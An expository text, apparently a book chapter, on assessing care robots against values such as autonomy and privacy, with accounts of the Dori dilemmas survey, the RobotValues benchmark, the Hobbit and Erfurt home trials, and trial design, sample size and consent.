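On the usual view, consistency means treating like cases alike. Suppose a care home lets its robot watch for falls in the corridor but not in the bathroom, and lets one resident switch off medicine reminders but not another. These cases may not be alike, because people undress in bathrooms, and one resident may take vitamins while the other takes something that is dangerous to skip. If the staff cannot name a relevant difference, a relative could rightly call the decisions inconsistent. The staff can check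 by asking whether they would make the same decision if the two residents swapped medicines.

The worry about excuses is more serious, because a team that wants to keep its camera can nearly always find something special about the current case. In the invented example of the medicine robot, the woman might have to argue with her son, the nurse and the developer over one small decision after another, and lose a little each time. A fixed ranking protects her because she doesn't have to win the same argument every week.

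Defenders of case-by-case judgement can answer by requiring the team to write down its reason for each decision, so that someone outside the team can review the decision and overturn it. The note should state which value the team set aside, which fact about the situation decided it, whom the team asked, and what would reverse the decision. In the invented example, it might read: "She is taking a new medicine for four weeks, and her doctor says that missing two doses in a row is dangerous. She has agreed that the robot will tell the nurse if that happens. The arrangement ends with the course." A reviewer can check every part of this. A note that gave only "safety" as the reason would be inadequate, because it would justify the same decision in any home. The end date also matters because, as Leineweber and colleagues point out, people's interests may change as they get used to a robot, and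 teams need to reassess from time to time.

Written reasons are only a partial remedy. People can write respectable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds, and a reviewer who works for the same care provider may approve them without much thought. But a ranking also leaves room for excuses. A carer who wants to overrule a refusal can accept that autonomy comes first and still call the likely harm major, or doubt that the person understood the question. The decision then appears to follow from the ranking, and nobody records the judgement it actually depended on.

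For competent adults, it is probably best to keep autonomy as the default, as Sorell and Draper proposed, and to require anyone who wants to depart from it to justify doing so in writing. The woman would then know beforehand what the robot will do, which she could not know if others settled each conflict only after it arose.

### A camera in the bathroom and a refused tablet

People who know care work well can judge the same situation differently. In *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) put two dilemmas to 25 medical staff, including nurses, and 22 caregivers. The researchers, based in South Korea, were designing Dori, a teddy bear robot for frail people who live at home.

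In the first dilemma, Mr A has nearly fallen twice. He leaves the bathroom door open so that the robot can monitor him, but he does not want it watching while he undresses. Participants answered questions, on scales from 1 to 7, about the robot's watching and filming.

| Question | Caregivers | Medical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Does the robot's watching harm dignity (1) or serve treatment (7)? | 6.05 | 4.88 |
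| If the older person asks it to stop filming, should it continue (1) or stop at once (7)? | 3.82 | 5.28 |
| Does privacy (1) or detecting falls (7) matter more? | 6.41 | 5.48 |
| Does telling the family about bowel movements and health seriously invade privacy (1) or not (7)? | 5.82 | 4.72 |
| Should older people or their guardians be barred from changing sensitive settings (1) or allowed to (7)? | 4.86 | 5.08 |

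Medical staff and caregivers both thought that detecting falls mattered more than privacy. When the person tells the robot to stop, medical staff leaned towards having it obey at once, while caregivers leaned slightly the other way. Kim and colleagues suggested that caregivers see watching as part of their job. But caregivers were also inclined to let older people or their guardians change the settings, so they seem to have been more comfortable with choices made in advance than on the spot.

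In the second dilemma, Mr K's lunchtime medicine makes him very sleepy. He doesn't want it today and ignores the robot, which keeps hovering around him and telling him to take it. Caregivers and medical staff were both against the robot stopping at the first refusal, with averages of 3.09 and 3.20 respectively, and leaned towards it giving up after about three attempts.

The medical staff's answers fit the argument for deciding by context. The staff gave a refusal far more weight when a camera was filming someone in the bathroom than when a man turned down a tablet. A ranking that gave autonomy one fixed place would not capture that difference.

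The split between the two professions is less certain. The researchers asked ten questions across the two dilemmas, and four produced differences that would be significant if tested alone. Asking more questions makes a chance difference more likely, and under the simplest correction for ten questions, a p-value would have to be below 0.005. The smallest here was 0.018. The wording may also have influenced some answers. In one question, the researchers pointed out that the robot is not a person before asking whether its filming undermined dignity. Most importantly, they did not put the dilemmas to older people, and assumed that older people's goals would match those of their families. The focus groups in the three European countries give some reason to doubt this.

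Kim and colleagues tried to ease the bathroom dilemma by changing what the robot stores. Dori's software finds 33 points on the body in each camera image, such as the shoulders, hips and knees, and uses 17 of them to work out the person's posture. In a test of a sudden fall, the estimated hip angle changed from 0 degrees (standing) to about 70 degrees in an abnormal direction. Dori can therefore record that somebody has fallen without storing a picture.

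This improves privacy in the sense of secrecy, because there is no stored image to leak. It does less for privacy in the sense of control. Mr A asked the robot not to monitor him while he undressed, but the redesigned robot would still point a camera at him, and he can't see what the software discards. He might accept the arrangement once someone had explained it, but that would be his decision. In 2022 the researchers had not yet tried Dori in a home.

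The researchers followed the caregivers on the rules about refusals, since the robot would take over part of their work. If the user says "turn off the camera", Dori explains why it is monitoring and stops only if the user refuses again. During some care tasks it checks up to three times. It prompts three times about medicine, then stops and sends a record to the family and medical staff. Sorell and Draper would have had it tell only Mr K. Neither rule deals with his reason for refusing, which is that the medicine makes him sleepy. He needs to talk to whoever prescribed it, and a record of three refusals might lead to that conversation or only to more pressure.

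### When the robot itself has to choose

So far, the robot has carried out decisions that people made. But developers increasingly use *vision-language models*, which take in images and text and answer in words, to plan a household robot's actions. Such a robot may face a conflict that nobody foresaw, with only seconds to respond and no one to consult.

The case for fixed rules is stronger for robots because judging by context requires knowledge of the context, which a robot often lacks. The balcony rule rests on this limitation, since the robot cannot tell whether the person is competent to make the request. Written reasons are also less useful when a model produces them, because it can give a fluent explanation that played no part in its choice. A fault in a model can also recur in every home that uses it, whereas a nurse's misjudgement affects the people in that nurse's care. It therefore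 seems sensible for people to do the contextual judging beforehand and give the robot a few firm instructions, such as when to stop and when to call someone.

In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested whether a robot follows its instructions, using RobotValues, a benchmark of 8,707 computer-generated household scenes. In one, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall in tears. The robot could clean the floor before somebody slips, or try to comfort her.

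The researchers built the scenes from a type of room, a time of day and details of respondents to the World Values Survey, which covered 64 countries. Language models then wrote a situation and 17 possible actions, each intended to serve a different value. Eight of these values came from the list by Abbo and colleagues, and the rest from earlier work on norms for household robots. The models also described how each person affected might react to each action, and the researchers used these reactions to label the value that the action served. An image generator produced the robot's view of the room. Automatic filters and one researcher's check of the images removed almost half of the original 16,000 scenarios.

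Han and colleagues gave the scenes to ten vision-language models used in robotics, most of them small, with two to eight billion parameters. They first asked each model for the most appropriate action. They ranked the values by counting each choice as a win for the chosen action's value over the values of the actions the model had passed over. Safety and accommodation, which means fitting in with people's routines, ranked high. Privacy ranked low for many of the models.

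The researchers then told the models which value to put first. When that value matched the model's earlier choice, the models picked a suitable action in 65% to 80% of cases. When it conflicted with the earlier choice, they did so in only 13% to 25% of cases, compared with about 20% for picking at random. Misunderstanding was only part of the problem, because even when a model could correctly say which value an action served, its success rate stayed between 16% and 29%.

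After Han and colleagues further trained one of the smallest models on part of the benchmark, its success in conflicting cases rose from 18% to 78% on scenes it had not seen. On a separate set of written questions about values, its score rose only from 48% to 54%. These results may not apply to the largest current models, but they show that writing "privacy first" into a robot's instructions is no evidence that the robot will put privacy first. A team therefore has to test the particular model it plans to use.

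### What generated scenes leave out

The homes in RobotValues have no real residents, and a language model predicted the reactions that determined which value an action served. Survey details such as age, occupation and country make the scenes more varied, but the reactions are still predictions, not residents' opinions. The benchmark could miss a concern that the models did not generate, such as the Swiss relatives' objection to a robot knowing family stories.

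The low ranking of privacy is also hard to interpret. Han and colleagues found it worrying because privacy matters to many people who might live with a household robot. But they had designed the scenes so that no action was clearly better than the others, so a model that passed over the private option was not necessarily wrong. A robot that must choose between preventing a fall and looking away from an open letter should probably prevent the fall. A low average could mean that the models neglected privacy or that less privacy was at stake in the scenes. To find out which, researchers would need to know what the people in such situations would want.

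Each scene also ends after a single decision, when the model picks an action from a list. In a home, a third reminder feels different from the first, a refusal may refer to last night's argument, and a person who has felt watched all week may start closing doors. A prompt can mention such a history in a few lines but cannot show how it develops. The researchers also kept the robot's body out of the images so that the benchmark would suit any machine. That makes sense for comparing models, but how people feel about a robot following them to the bathroom may depend a good deal on its body.

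The benchmark is still useful before a home trial, because developers can repeat thousands of conflicts without putting anyone at risk. A model that ignores a privacy instruction in these tests is not ready to be used in a bathroom. If it passes, the team can move on to the rules of a particular household. In the invented example, the researchers could set up the robot in the woman's kitchen and stay while she refuses a pretend dose. They would see whether the robot accepts her refusal and whom it tells, and she could change the rules before it gives its first real reminder.

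## Choosing the setting, the length and the comparison

A robot may accept a pretend refusal while researchers are in the kitchen, but behave differently after three weeks alone with its owner. The owner may change too. Before a trial, a team has to decide where to hold it, how long it should last, how much help the robot will get and what to compare the robot with.

### Where to test, and in what order

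*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* recommends evaluating aged-care robots in four stages. The first uses simulations and recorded data to test, for example, how quickly a robot recovers after losing track of its position. In the second, representative users try the robot in a laboratory, where the team checks the emergency stop, how close the robot comes to people, and the consent procedure. Pilot studies lasting weeks or months in real homes then show whether the robot fits into daily work and whether people can understand and reverse its privacy settings. Finally, long-term deployments show how much maintenance the robot needs and whether people keep using it.

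A robot that succeeds at one stage may still fail at the next. The review therefore recommends recording the same core measures at every stage, including near misses, false alarms per resident per day, changes in carers' workload, the time taken to recover from faults, and how often people mute or pause the robot. A team can then see whether false alarms increase once the robot leaves the laboratory. The early stages can show that a robot obeys the word "no", but a team has to study it in an older woman's own home to learn whether she feels free to say "no" to a machine her son has paid for.

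The choice between a care home and a private home also affects what a trial can show. Care homes have staff who can learn to reset a robot, and their rooms are similar, so a solution that works in one room often works in the next. But their corridors contain walkers, hoists and other people. In a private home there may be nobody to help for hours, and every floor plan is different. Success in a care home is therefore weak evidence that a robot would work in a private home. The team also needs a setting where the value being studied is at stake. In the invented example, the medicine robot can displace the son's morning call only in a home where he used to make one.

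Within either setting, researchers usually pick places that suit the robot. In the European Hobbit trial, the researchers turned down homes with stairs, high doorsteps, fixed carpets or pets that roamed freely. In the others, they removed some carpets and mirrors and sometimes laid ramps over thresholds. These were sensible precautions, but the results apply only to people who have such homes and are willing to rearrange them.

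### Hobbit: three weeks in 18 homes

Hobbit was a wheeled robot with one arm, a touchscreen and a head that turned. It was mainly meant to prevent and detect falls, but it could also pick things up from the floor, deliver reminders, call for help, and offer games and exercises. *Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajones, 2023) describes a trial that rotated five of these robots through the homes of people aged 75 and over between April and August 2015. All the participants lived alone and had at least a moderate problem with movement, sight or hearing. The team had already tried the robot in a laboratory and in two pilot trials in Vienna.

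Publications about the trial give different numbers of households. Bajones counts 18 (seven in Austria, seven in Sweden and four in Greece). *Results of Field Trials with a Mobile Service Robot for Older Adults* (Bajones, Fischinger and colleagues, 2020) reports on 16, because data were missing for two people. *Social service robots to support independent living* (Pripfl, Körtner and colleagues, 2016) covers only seven, probably the Austrian ones. A reviewer who treated these as separate trials would count some people three times.

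Each household kept the Hobbit robot for about three weeks, with no schedule of tasks. Some earlier researchers had introduced one function at a time to avoid overwhelming people, but the Hobbit team made all functions available at once, as they would be in a product, to learn what people would keep using. The participants answered questionnaires before the trial, on about day 11, at the end and a week later. The researchers also interviewed them and their friends or relatives, and the robot kept logs. The team combined these sources because older people tend to praise developers and blame themselves when a prototype fails.

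The robots were in use on 268 days, not counting introduction days and days when they were switched off. Bajones's daily records, totalled across the two halves of the trial, show that the functions worked unevenly.

| Function | Days fully working | Days partly working | Days not working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing music and other audio | 235 | 15 | 18 |
| Coming when called | 192 | 48 | 28 |
| Driving to a chosen place | 183 | 61 | 24 |
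| Handling emergencies | 155 | 82 | 31 |
| Following the user | 40 | 31 | 197 |
| Calendar reminders | 18 | 147 | 103 |
| Picking up an object | 14 | 87 | 167 |

The thesis reports higher percentages because it counts a partly working day as half a working day. By that method the robot could pick things up about 21% of the time, but the function worked fully on only 5% of days. Of the 11 users who judged the function, nine said it worked badly and one said it worked well.

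The robots also started 555 emergency calls by themselves, and users started another 94, although no real emergency occurred during the trial. The robots raised roughly two false alarms per day of use, many of them caused by the fall detector or by exercises that the robot mistook for an emergency gesture. The trial could therefore show how much the function disturbed people, but not whether it would have helped someone who had fallen.

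Most users found the robot easy to operate, mainly through the touchscreen, since it usually failed to recognise their speech. But most saw it more as a toy than as something that would help them stay at home longer, and none felt that it had helped with a situation they would have struggled to manage alone. Some exercised more, and one called the robot a treasure because it gave her something new to explore.

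All but one participant considered Hobbit safe to have at home, but nobody felt safer because of it. The exception pointed out that the emergency button would be out of reach "if I would lie on the floor". On a scale measuring fear of falling at home, seven of the 16 people in the analysis were more worried a week after the trial than before it, six had the same score and three were less worried. These changes were not statistically significant. Ten people became more negative about emotions when interacting with robots, and two became more positive. Bajones took this as a sign that the trial had caused insecurity and anxiety, although people may simply have stopped expecting the robot to be like a friend or pet.

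Bajones and colleagues reported more positive results in their paper, writing that everyone interacted with the robot daily and believed it would be part of future care for older people. But according to the thesis, many participants felt obliged to try the robot every day because they had joined a trial, so daily use does not show that they needed it. Pripfl and colleagues suggested that the robot was too slow and unreliable, and its users too healthy, for it to make them feel more secure. Users thought a finished version would matter more to frailer and lonelier people. They may be right, but the trial could not test this because it did not include those people and the finished version did not exist.

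### One week in each of 20 homes in Erfurt

Three years later, *Living with a Mobile Companion Robot in your Own Apartment* (Gross, Scheidig and colleagues, 2019) reported on the use of a more limited robot in 20 homes in Erfurt, Germany. The users, aged 62 to 94, lived alone in two residential complexes for older people. The robot had no arm, and it had no speech recognition because the older people did not want their voices processed in the cloud. It greeted its users in the morning and at the door, reminded them of appointments and suggested activities such as a walk.

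The team prepared in stages that resemble those recommended for aged care. They tested the robot in a model home, then for several days in the apartments of project staff, and then for two days with an older volunteer. Between January and June 2018, each participant had the robot for a week, including five full days without a technician in the home. A researcher telephoned participants most evenings and interviewed them for two hours at the end.

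The robots were operational for 2,752 of the 3,063 hours they spent in the homes, or about 90%, and for 39% in the worst case. These percentages do not show how much more reliable the robots were than Hobbit, because Gross and colleagues counted the hours when the robots were running, whereas the Hobbit team recorded whether each function worked on a given day. A robot can be running and still fail to find its user, which happened in 22% of the 798 searches that Gross and colleagues analysed.

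Twelve of the 20 participants reacted positively to at least three of the robot's four main routines, and 11 (55%) liked its unprompted reminders and suggestions. In the second half of the trial, when the robot was more stable and gave more reminders, approval of the reminders reached 90%. If the 55% and 90% refer to the same question, hardly anyone in the first half can have liked the reminders. The overall figure therefore combines reactions to two different versions of the robot. A team that improves its robot during a trial should report the results for each version separately, and even then the later participants may differ from the earlier ones.

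The Erfurt robot sometimes got confused between pieces of furniture, stopped and asked for help. Most participants found this funny, and Gross and colleagues thought it kept them mentally active. It is hard to know after only a week whether they would still have been amused in the third month. The researchers also warned that most participants were comfortable with technology, patient and eager for the project to succeed.

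### How to tell when the novelty has worn off

People behave differently when a robot is new, and this *novelty effect* fades with time. Some may talk to the robot more, forgive more of its mistakes and show it to visitors. Others are cautious at first and relax later. According to *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, interest rises in the first weeks of many projects and then declines.

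Researchers need a record of each person's use over time to detect the effect, because a total can hide it. Suppose the woman in the invented example talks to her medicine robot 12 times a day in the first week, five in the third, and two from the sixth week to the twelfth. Over a three-week trial, she would average about eight conversations a day, four times her eventual rate. The team should keep recording until use has stayed level for several weeks.

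A decline can have other causes, so the log should also record faults, illnesses, holidays and software changes. If households start on different dates and use falls in the third week in each household, the novelty wearing off is a more likely explanation than the weather. Updates can make the robot seem new again. The aged care review recommends refreshing the content regularly to keep people interested, but measuring the novelty effect requires a period when nothing changes.

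Novelty can also distort the evidence about values. In the first week, the woman may take her tablet whenever the robot asks because she is curious or doesn't want to seem ungrateful. She may not start refusing until the fifth week, and a trial that ended earlier would not test whether the robot respects her refusal. A decline in use can be harmless, since two conversations a day may be all she wants.

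Following the same person over time is harder in public places. In *RoboCafé in the Open*, Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026) ran a talking robot that made coffee in a university building. Over the 12 days they analysed, 108 customers placed 148 orders. Only 15 people came back, and they made 40 return visits in total. On first visits, the robot answered a median of six remarks, and it answered at least one in 84% of visits. On return visits, the median was 0.5, and the robot answered none in half of the visits.

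The drop in conversation on return visits looks like a novelty effect, but the robot's style had also changed. On some days it made small talk, and on others it kept to the order and ignored remarks that were not meant for it. Pineda and colleagues had planned to alternate the two styles, but after they excluded three days because of setup errors, all the talkative days fell in the first two weeks and the third week was entirely order-only. Return visits tend to come later in a study, so some customers may have said less because the robot did. Three regulars also made 22 of the 40 return visits, and they may just have wanted to order coffee. The researchers therefore described the pattern without claiming a cause. Using both styles every week and comparing each person's first and later visits under the same style would have made the cause clearer.

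The robot was meant to recognise returning customers by the email address they typed, but it did so on only 16 of 40 return visits. Its most frequent visitor typed different gibberish every time. The researchers had avoided face recognition because of concerns about consent, so they had to identify people afterwards from video. A numbered loyalty card might have been a less intrusive way to study repeat visits, though people could lose or share it.

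### Three years in Hangzhou

Su Jun of Tsinghua University and Zhou Chaonan, the chair of the Runze Group, lead a much longer project in China, which began in Beijing in 2025. The team plans to place robots and similar devices in 300 to 500 households across the country and follow them for three years. *潮声丨和机器人做三年“室友”* (张 and 陈, 2026), a report for the news site Zhejiang Online, describes the project's start in Hangzhou, where 30 households received two devices each in early August 2026. Most of the participants are older people who live alone or whose children have moved out. One device is a small robot with an arm that plays board games such as Chinese chess. The other looks like a little dog, tells stories and answers questions.

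According to the article, three months would be enough to learn whether older people will use a robot, but the project is longer because the researchers also want to know how it affects their state of mind, habits and relationships. Jie Yulong, a member of the team, said that a single visit cannot reveal such effects and that people do not always use a robot as the manual describes. Interest in care robots has faded in the city before. About ten years ago, the city's social welfare centre acquired a group of them, and residents at first enjoyed talking to them. The residents lost interest because the conversations were repetitive and the controls were awkward, and in less than two years the robots were no longer used.

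The team visited all 30 households at the end of August. Most kept the devices in the living room, and the older people could wake them and make requests without help. When asked to choose, most said the device was more like a partner with some ideas of its own than an appliance. Speech recognition has improved greatly since the Hobbit trial, but the talking device still often made errors with regional accents, and people used it less after a few wrong answers. It was also too quiet for some people. The chess-playing device was louder and had a clearer purpose, and many households used it more.

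These findings come from the first month, when novelty is likely to be strongest, so they are better evidence about learning to use the devices than about companionship. The researchers plan to visit every two months, or about 18 times in three years, and these visits might themselves make someone who lives alone feel less lonely. The manufacturers will also adapt the devices in response to feedback, and people who dislike them can leave at any time. If the team averages only the answers of those who remain, average satisfaction may rise even if nobody becomes more satisfied. The article mentions no households that receive the visits but no robot. Without such a comparison group, it would be unclear even after three years how much of any change the robots had caused.

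### How much help the robot gets

Home trials of autonomous robots usually include a lot of human help. Hobbit's users could telephone a contact person at any hour, and technicians came to repair the hardware. In Erfurt, the team restarted crashed programs over the internet, and participants sometimes had to push the robot onto its charger and turn a key. Luperto (2022), in *User Feedback and Remote Supervision for Assisted Living with Mobile Robots*, reports that remote supervision increased acceptance of the robots in a study totalling 130 weeks in ten older people's apartments.

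Such trials evaluate a robot together with its support team, so the results may not apply to a family that buys the robot and has only a weekday helpline. Researchers should therefore record every intervention, including who stepped in, how long it took and whether the user had to ask. They should also count a remote technician who can see through the robot's camera among the people who may affect privacy.

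How autonomous the robot should be depends on what the team wants to know. A hidden operator can time the reminders for a few days if the question is whether the woman in the invented example prefers one reminder or two, but the robot has to work without the operator if the question is whether she can rely on it. The team should keep the level of human help constant within a trial or change it on a planned date. Otherwise, trust may grow because the technicians have become quicker.

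### Four ways to make a comparison

Suppose that, in the invented example, women who live with the medicine robot for three months report a stronger sense of control over their day. The robot may have caused this, but the women may also have recovered from a winter illness or enjoyed the researchers' visits. Each kind of comparison rules out some of these other explanations.

| Design | Who is compared | Rival explanations it removes | What it leaves open |
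|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | The same people without the robot and then with it | Lasting differences between people | Novelty, the season, changes in health, extra attention |
| Crossover | The same people with and without the robot, in random order | Lasting differences between people, and changes over time that affect both orders alike | Effects that continue after the robot has gone, novelty |
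| Randomised groups | People who get the robot by lot and people who do not | Systematic differences between the groups at the start, and outside events that affect both | Novelty, extra attention, unequal dropout |
| Observational | People who chose a robot and people who did not | Differences that the researchers measured well and adjusted for | Differences they did not measure |

The Hobbit trial illustrates the weakness of a before-and-after comparison. For the first 11 days the robot waited for commands. It then switched, unannounced, to a companion mode in which it used the person's name, started conversations and offered to return favours. Bajones attributed changes in acceptance after the switch mainly to the new mode, but by then everyone had also spent more time with the robot. The switch had no detectable influence on the ratings, but this is hard to interpret because a benefit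 of the companion mode might have offset the effect of fading novelty. The functions worked about equally well in both halves, which rules out a change in reliability as an explanation. The team could have separated the effect of the mode from that of time by starting half of the households in companion mode.

That would have been a crossover design. It works only if the first condition doesn't affect the second, or if the researchers allow for such *carryover effects*. *An Introduction to Causal Inference Methods for Observational Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Lee, Ajaykumar and colleagues, 2023) advises analysing each person's conditions as a sequence when substantial carryover is likely. Carryover is a serious problem for the medicine robot. If the son stops telephoning while his mother has the robot, he may not start again when it leaves, so her weeks without it would no longer resemble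 her life before. Other studies aim to measure lasting effects, such as a trial that withdrew the robot from autistic children to see what effects remained.

Assigning people to separate groups by lot avoids carryover. It also tends to balance differences that nobody thought to measure, although in a small trial the groups may still differ by chance. If the comparison group receives nothing, any benefit in the robot group could come from having a new gadget and regular visitors. Giving the comparison group a tablet with the same reminders and the same number of visits would show what the robot's body and movement add. A similar question arises in the aged care review about monitoring, because fixed sensors can already detect many falls and unusual routines without a robot. If withholding the robot seems unfair, the comparison group can receive one when the trial ends.

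Randomisation is sometimes impossible, for example when people have already bought their robots. Lee and colleagues imagine a company that offers customers a feature that makes a household robot follow them from room to room. Customers who switch it on use the robot more, but perhaps only because they already trusted robots more. Trust is then a *confounder*, because it influences both whether customers switch the feature on and how much they use the robot. Researchers can compare customers with similar levels of trust only if they have measured it, and questionnaires measure trust imperfectly. The same problem would affect any comparison between families who volunteer for a home robot and families who decline.

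For many trials that evaluate a robot against human values, a randomised comparison with a waiting-list group seems the best choice once the robot is reliable. Before then, such a comparison would be expensive and would mostly measure the effects of a faulty prototype. A before-and-after study is good enough for finding problems, as long as nobody claims that the robot caused the change.

### How many people a comparison needs

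Researchers can estimate how many people they need from the smallest difference they want to detect. They express this difference in *standard deviations*, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. If scores for sense of control have a standard deviation of 10 points, a 5-point difference is half a standard deviation. The average person with a robot would then score higher than about 69% of people without one, which could be a worthwhile benefit.

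By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For two equal groups of separate individuals, the number needed in each is then approximately

n = 15.7 / d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations. For half a standard deviation, this gives 63 people per group, or 64 after a small correction because researchers also have to estimate the spread from their data. With only 20 per group, the smallest difference they can reliably detect is about 0.9 standard deviations. The average person with a robot would have to score higher than about 82% of the others. Few home robots are likely to improve anyone's sense of control that much, so a trial of this size would probably miss a moderate benefit. It would also miss moderate harm.

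Care homes need more people because residents of the same home share staff, meals and routines, and their answers tend to be alike. A robot in the lounge affects everyone there, so researchers often have to assign whole homes to one condition or the other. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between homes. If it is 0.05 and 15 residents take part in each home, the required number grows by a factor of

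1 + (15 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.7

Even a weak resemblance among residents raises the number of people needed per group from 64 to about 109. With 15 residents per home, the team needs at least eight homes per group, or 16 altogether, plus a few more to allow for residents who leave and for the small number of homes. Adding homes helps more than recruiting more residents in the same few homes.

A crossover trial can be much smaller than a trial with two separate groups because each person serves as their own comparison. If people's scores under the two conditions correlate at 0.5, a crossover trial needs about 34 people to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, compared with 128 split between two separate groups. The smaller sample is a good reason to use a crossover when carryover is unlikely, for instance when comparing two volume settings or two ways of wording a reminder.

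The same arithmetic helps interpret a non-significant result. A simple before-and-after comparison of 16 people can reliably detect only a shift of at least about three quarters of the standard deviation of their individual changes. The Hobbit trial found no clear evidence that the robot changed people's fear of falling, but it could easily have missed a moderate change in either direction.

### What small trials are good for

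Sixteen or 20 households are too few to measure a moderate effect but enough to reveal common problems. If a problem occurs in one home in five, a trial in ten homes has an 89% chance of encountering it at least once, assuming the homes are typical and the researchers recognise the problem. The Hobbit team learned in this way that the robot could misclassify reaching for the touchscreen as a gesture to come closer. They also found that people asked the robot to fetch things they had never taught it to recognise. The team needed no comparison group to make these discoveries, which suggested changes to the design.

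A small trial can easily miss rare harm. If a robot would seriously injure or frighten someone in one home in a hundred, a trial in 20 homes has only an 18% chance of detecting it. When nothing goes wrong in 20 homes, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. Finding no harm in a small trial is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the team still needs the earlier technical tests and a way to collect reports after the trial.

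Small trials with long interviews are especially useful for studying values because they can show how an effect comes about. If a questionnaire shows that a woman's sense of control has fallen slightly, an interview might reveal that she now gets up at eight to be dressed before the robot arrives. One such case is enough to disprove the claim that the robot does not change people's routines, though it does not show how many people change theirs. Researchers can then ask a better question in the next trial, such as whether people have changed when they get up and whether they wanted to.

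## Consent, bystanders, breakdowns and the end of a trial

A trial can violate the values it is supposed to test. Researchers record what happens in an older woman's kitchen to find out whether the hypothetical medicine robot respects her privacy. They may test whether it respects her autonomy while relying on a consent form that she signed because her son was keen on the project. If the robot helps her, they will probably still take it away after three months. The team has to plan for these problems before the robot arrives and keep checking for them until after it has gone.

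### A checklist for public places

Researchers seldom publish the practical mistakes they make in the field, so new teams repeat them. To record these lessons, Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) pooled 42 years of experience in North America and Europe in *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public*. They then interviewed six other researchers for an hour each and revised the list in response. The checklist has 48 cards, each with a topic on the front and concrete steps on the back, arranged in a grid of three phases by three domains. The entries below are a selection.

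| Phase | Robot | Human | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Site visits, testing at the site | Consent and compensation, data protection plan | Approval from whoever runs the site, accessibility |
| During | Support when errors occur, maintenance | Support for members of the public, checks that recording works | Answering questions, contact with cleaners and guards |
| After | Removing equipment, checking its condition | Long-term data storage, blurring faces in videos | Contact with local authorities, telling the public the results |

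Under the first-phase "Site Visits" card, the team goes to the site at the hour when the trial will run, tests the wireless connection in several spots, finds power sockets, and looks for gutters or stairs that could stop the robot. Such a visit would keep a team from bringing a robot that depends on hearing speech to a noisy festival. It can also show how people use a place. When Bu and colleagues temporarily moved their trash barrel robots to a triangular traffic island in New York, people complained that the robots were a danger. The island had a subway entrance in the middle and pharmacies nearby, and the robots got in the way of people's usual routes.

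The "Support for Members of the Public" card recommends giving people a way to contact the researchers during the trial, for example to have their data removed. Without one, someone who objects to a recording cannot act on the objection. The card also recommends preparing answers to common questions such as "What is the robot doing?" If each handler improvises, people may hear different accounts of the robot and so treat it differently.

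The "Engage with Local Authorities" step comes after the robot has left. The team thanks the building managers and technicians who helped and offers to send them the results, so that the people who hosted the trial can learn what it found. The results may also be useful to a manager who is thinking of buying such a robot.

Sydney Thompson, one of the checklist's creators, used it in 2025 for a trial in a university rotunda. It helped Thompson anticipate the building administrators' questions and reminded the robot's handlers to note unusual events. They recorded that more people stood around inside on a rainy day instead of walking through, which anyone using the data later would need to know. But the rotunda was busier than expected, so the robot moved more than planned and one of its motors overheated. All six interviewees thought the checklist could be useful, although nobody has compared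 teams that used it with teams that did not. Liang and colleagues also had no expert from the global south and expected some of their advice on what is appropriate to differ there.

### Passers-by and visitors

In the New York plazas, Bu and colleagues put up no posters in advance, because posters might have kept some people away and attracted others who came only for the robots. Instead, a researcher approached people after they had interacted with a robotic barrel and asked for their consent and for permission to use the footage. The team recorded spoken consent because a signed form would have been the only document linking participants to the study, which would have created a risk. The team did not ask people who only walked past. American research rules allow such changes to the consent process if the study poses minimal risk, the changes are necessary in practice, and they do not harm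 participants' rights or welfare.

The procedure was fair to people who had played with the robot, since they could still refuse the use of their footage. It did less for people who disliked the robot and took another path. Bu and colleagues warned that people with negative feelings may quietly avoid a robot, and that a team that overlooks them will interview a biased sample.

Signs would have told everyone about the recording. A sign works only if people notice it and can read it, so Liang and colleagues advise teams to keep checking its position. It also has to offer a way to opt out. If the only way to the subway leads past the camera, people cannot opt out by walking elsewhere, so the team needs to provide an unrecorded route or a way to have footage deleted by giving the time and place. Researchers may have good reasons to hide who is steering a robot until an encounter is over, but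 it is harder to justify hiding that the robot is recording.

Data protection law sets separate requirements. In the European Union, the GDPR applies whenever someone could identify a person from a recording, even if nobody asks for a name. It does not always require consent, because a university may have another legal basis, such as a public research task. The team must still tell people who is collecting the data, why, and for how long. It may collect only the data it needs for that purpose, and it must respond when people ask to see or delete their data, with some exceptions for research. Health data need a further justification, such as explicit consent. Before monitoring a public area systematically and on a large scale, the team must assess the risks. If it relies on consent, people must be able to withdraw as easily as they agreed. A sign can meet part of the duty to inform, but walking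 past it does not count as consent.

People in the United States may expect more privacy protection than they have. Those interviewed for *Is it always watching?* thought that the health privacy law HIPAA should cover home robots used for medical purposes, but it currently does not. In workshops that Axelsson and colleagues held, community groups asked whether the things people would tell a therapist should be just as confidential when they tell them to a wellbeing robot.

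Visitors to a home are in a weaker position than passers-by, because leaving means giving up the visit. An earlier survey cited in *Is it always watching?* found that American adults worried particularly about guests and children, who may know less about the risks. A homeowner can agree to have a robot but cannot consent for her guests, just as the students who had a Jibo robot in their rooms could not consent for theirs.

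In the invented example, the researchers could put a notice by the door and give the medicine robot a button that visibly switches off its microphone. But the woman would have to remember to press it, and a neighbour may not like to ask her to. It would be better to keep the microphone off except for a minute after each reminder. The team would lose some data about her conversations, but it has little right to that data.

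### Children and people with dementia

If a child is old enough to have a view, researchers need the child's agreement as well as a parent's permission. American research rules require this agreement, which they call *assent*, and do not count a mere failure to object. The researchers should explain what the robot does in words the child understands, and stop if the child wants to stop, even if the parents want to continue.

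Some interviewees wanted a robot to request permission for each use of a child's data. Their aim was good, but a robot is poorly suited to ask, because a child who thinks of it as a friend may say yes to please it. Frequent requests can also turn agreement into a habit. A person the child trusts could ask instead, at set times and with the robot out of the room.

People with dementia may be able to make some decisions but not others, and their ability can change from day to day. Someone who cannot follow how a company stores video may still know that she doesn't want a machine in her bedroom. In England and Wales, when an adult cannot consent to research, the researchers must ask someone who knows the person what he or she would probably want. They must also stop if the person shows signs of objecting, unless what they are doing protects the person from harm or discomfort.

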